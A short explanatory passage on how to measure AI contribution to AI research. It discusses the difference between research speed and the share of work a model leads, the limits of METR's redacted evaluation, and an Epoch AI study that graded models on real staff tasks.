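The speed of progress is different from the share of work that Claude leads. Claude could lead many tasks that contribute little to the next model, or greatly speed up research that people still direct. Outsiders also can't fully check METR's conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

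Another approach is to give models real work and grade the results, which avoids having to decide who led. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, did this with tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and applied the standards they would expect of human work. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. Such a test measures how well a model does an assigned task, but not how much of a joint project it led, since that also depends on who chose the task and what they did with the result.
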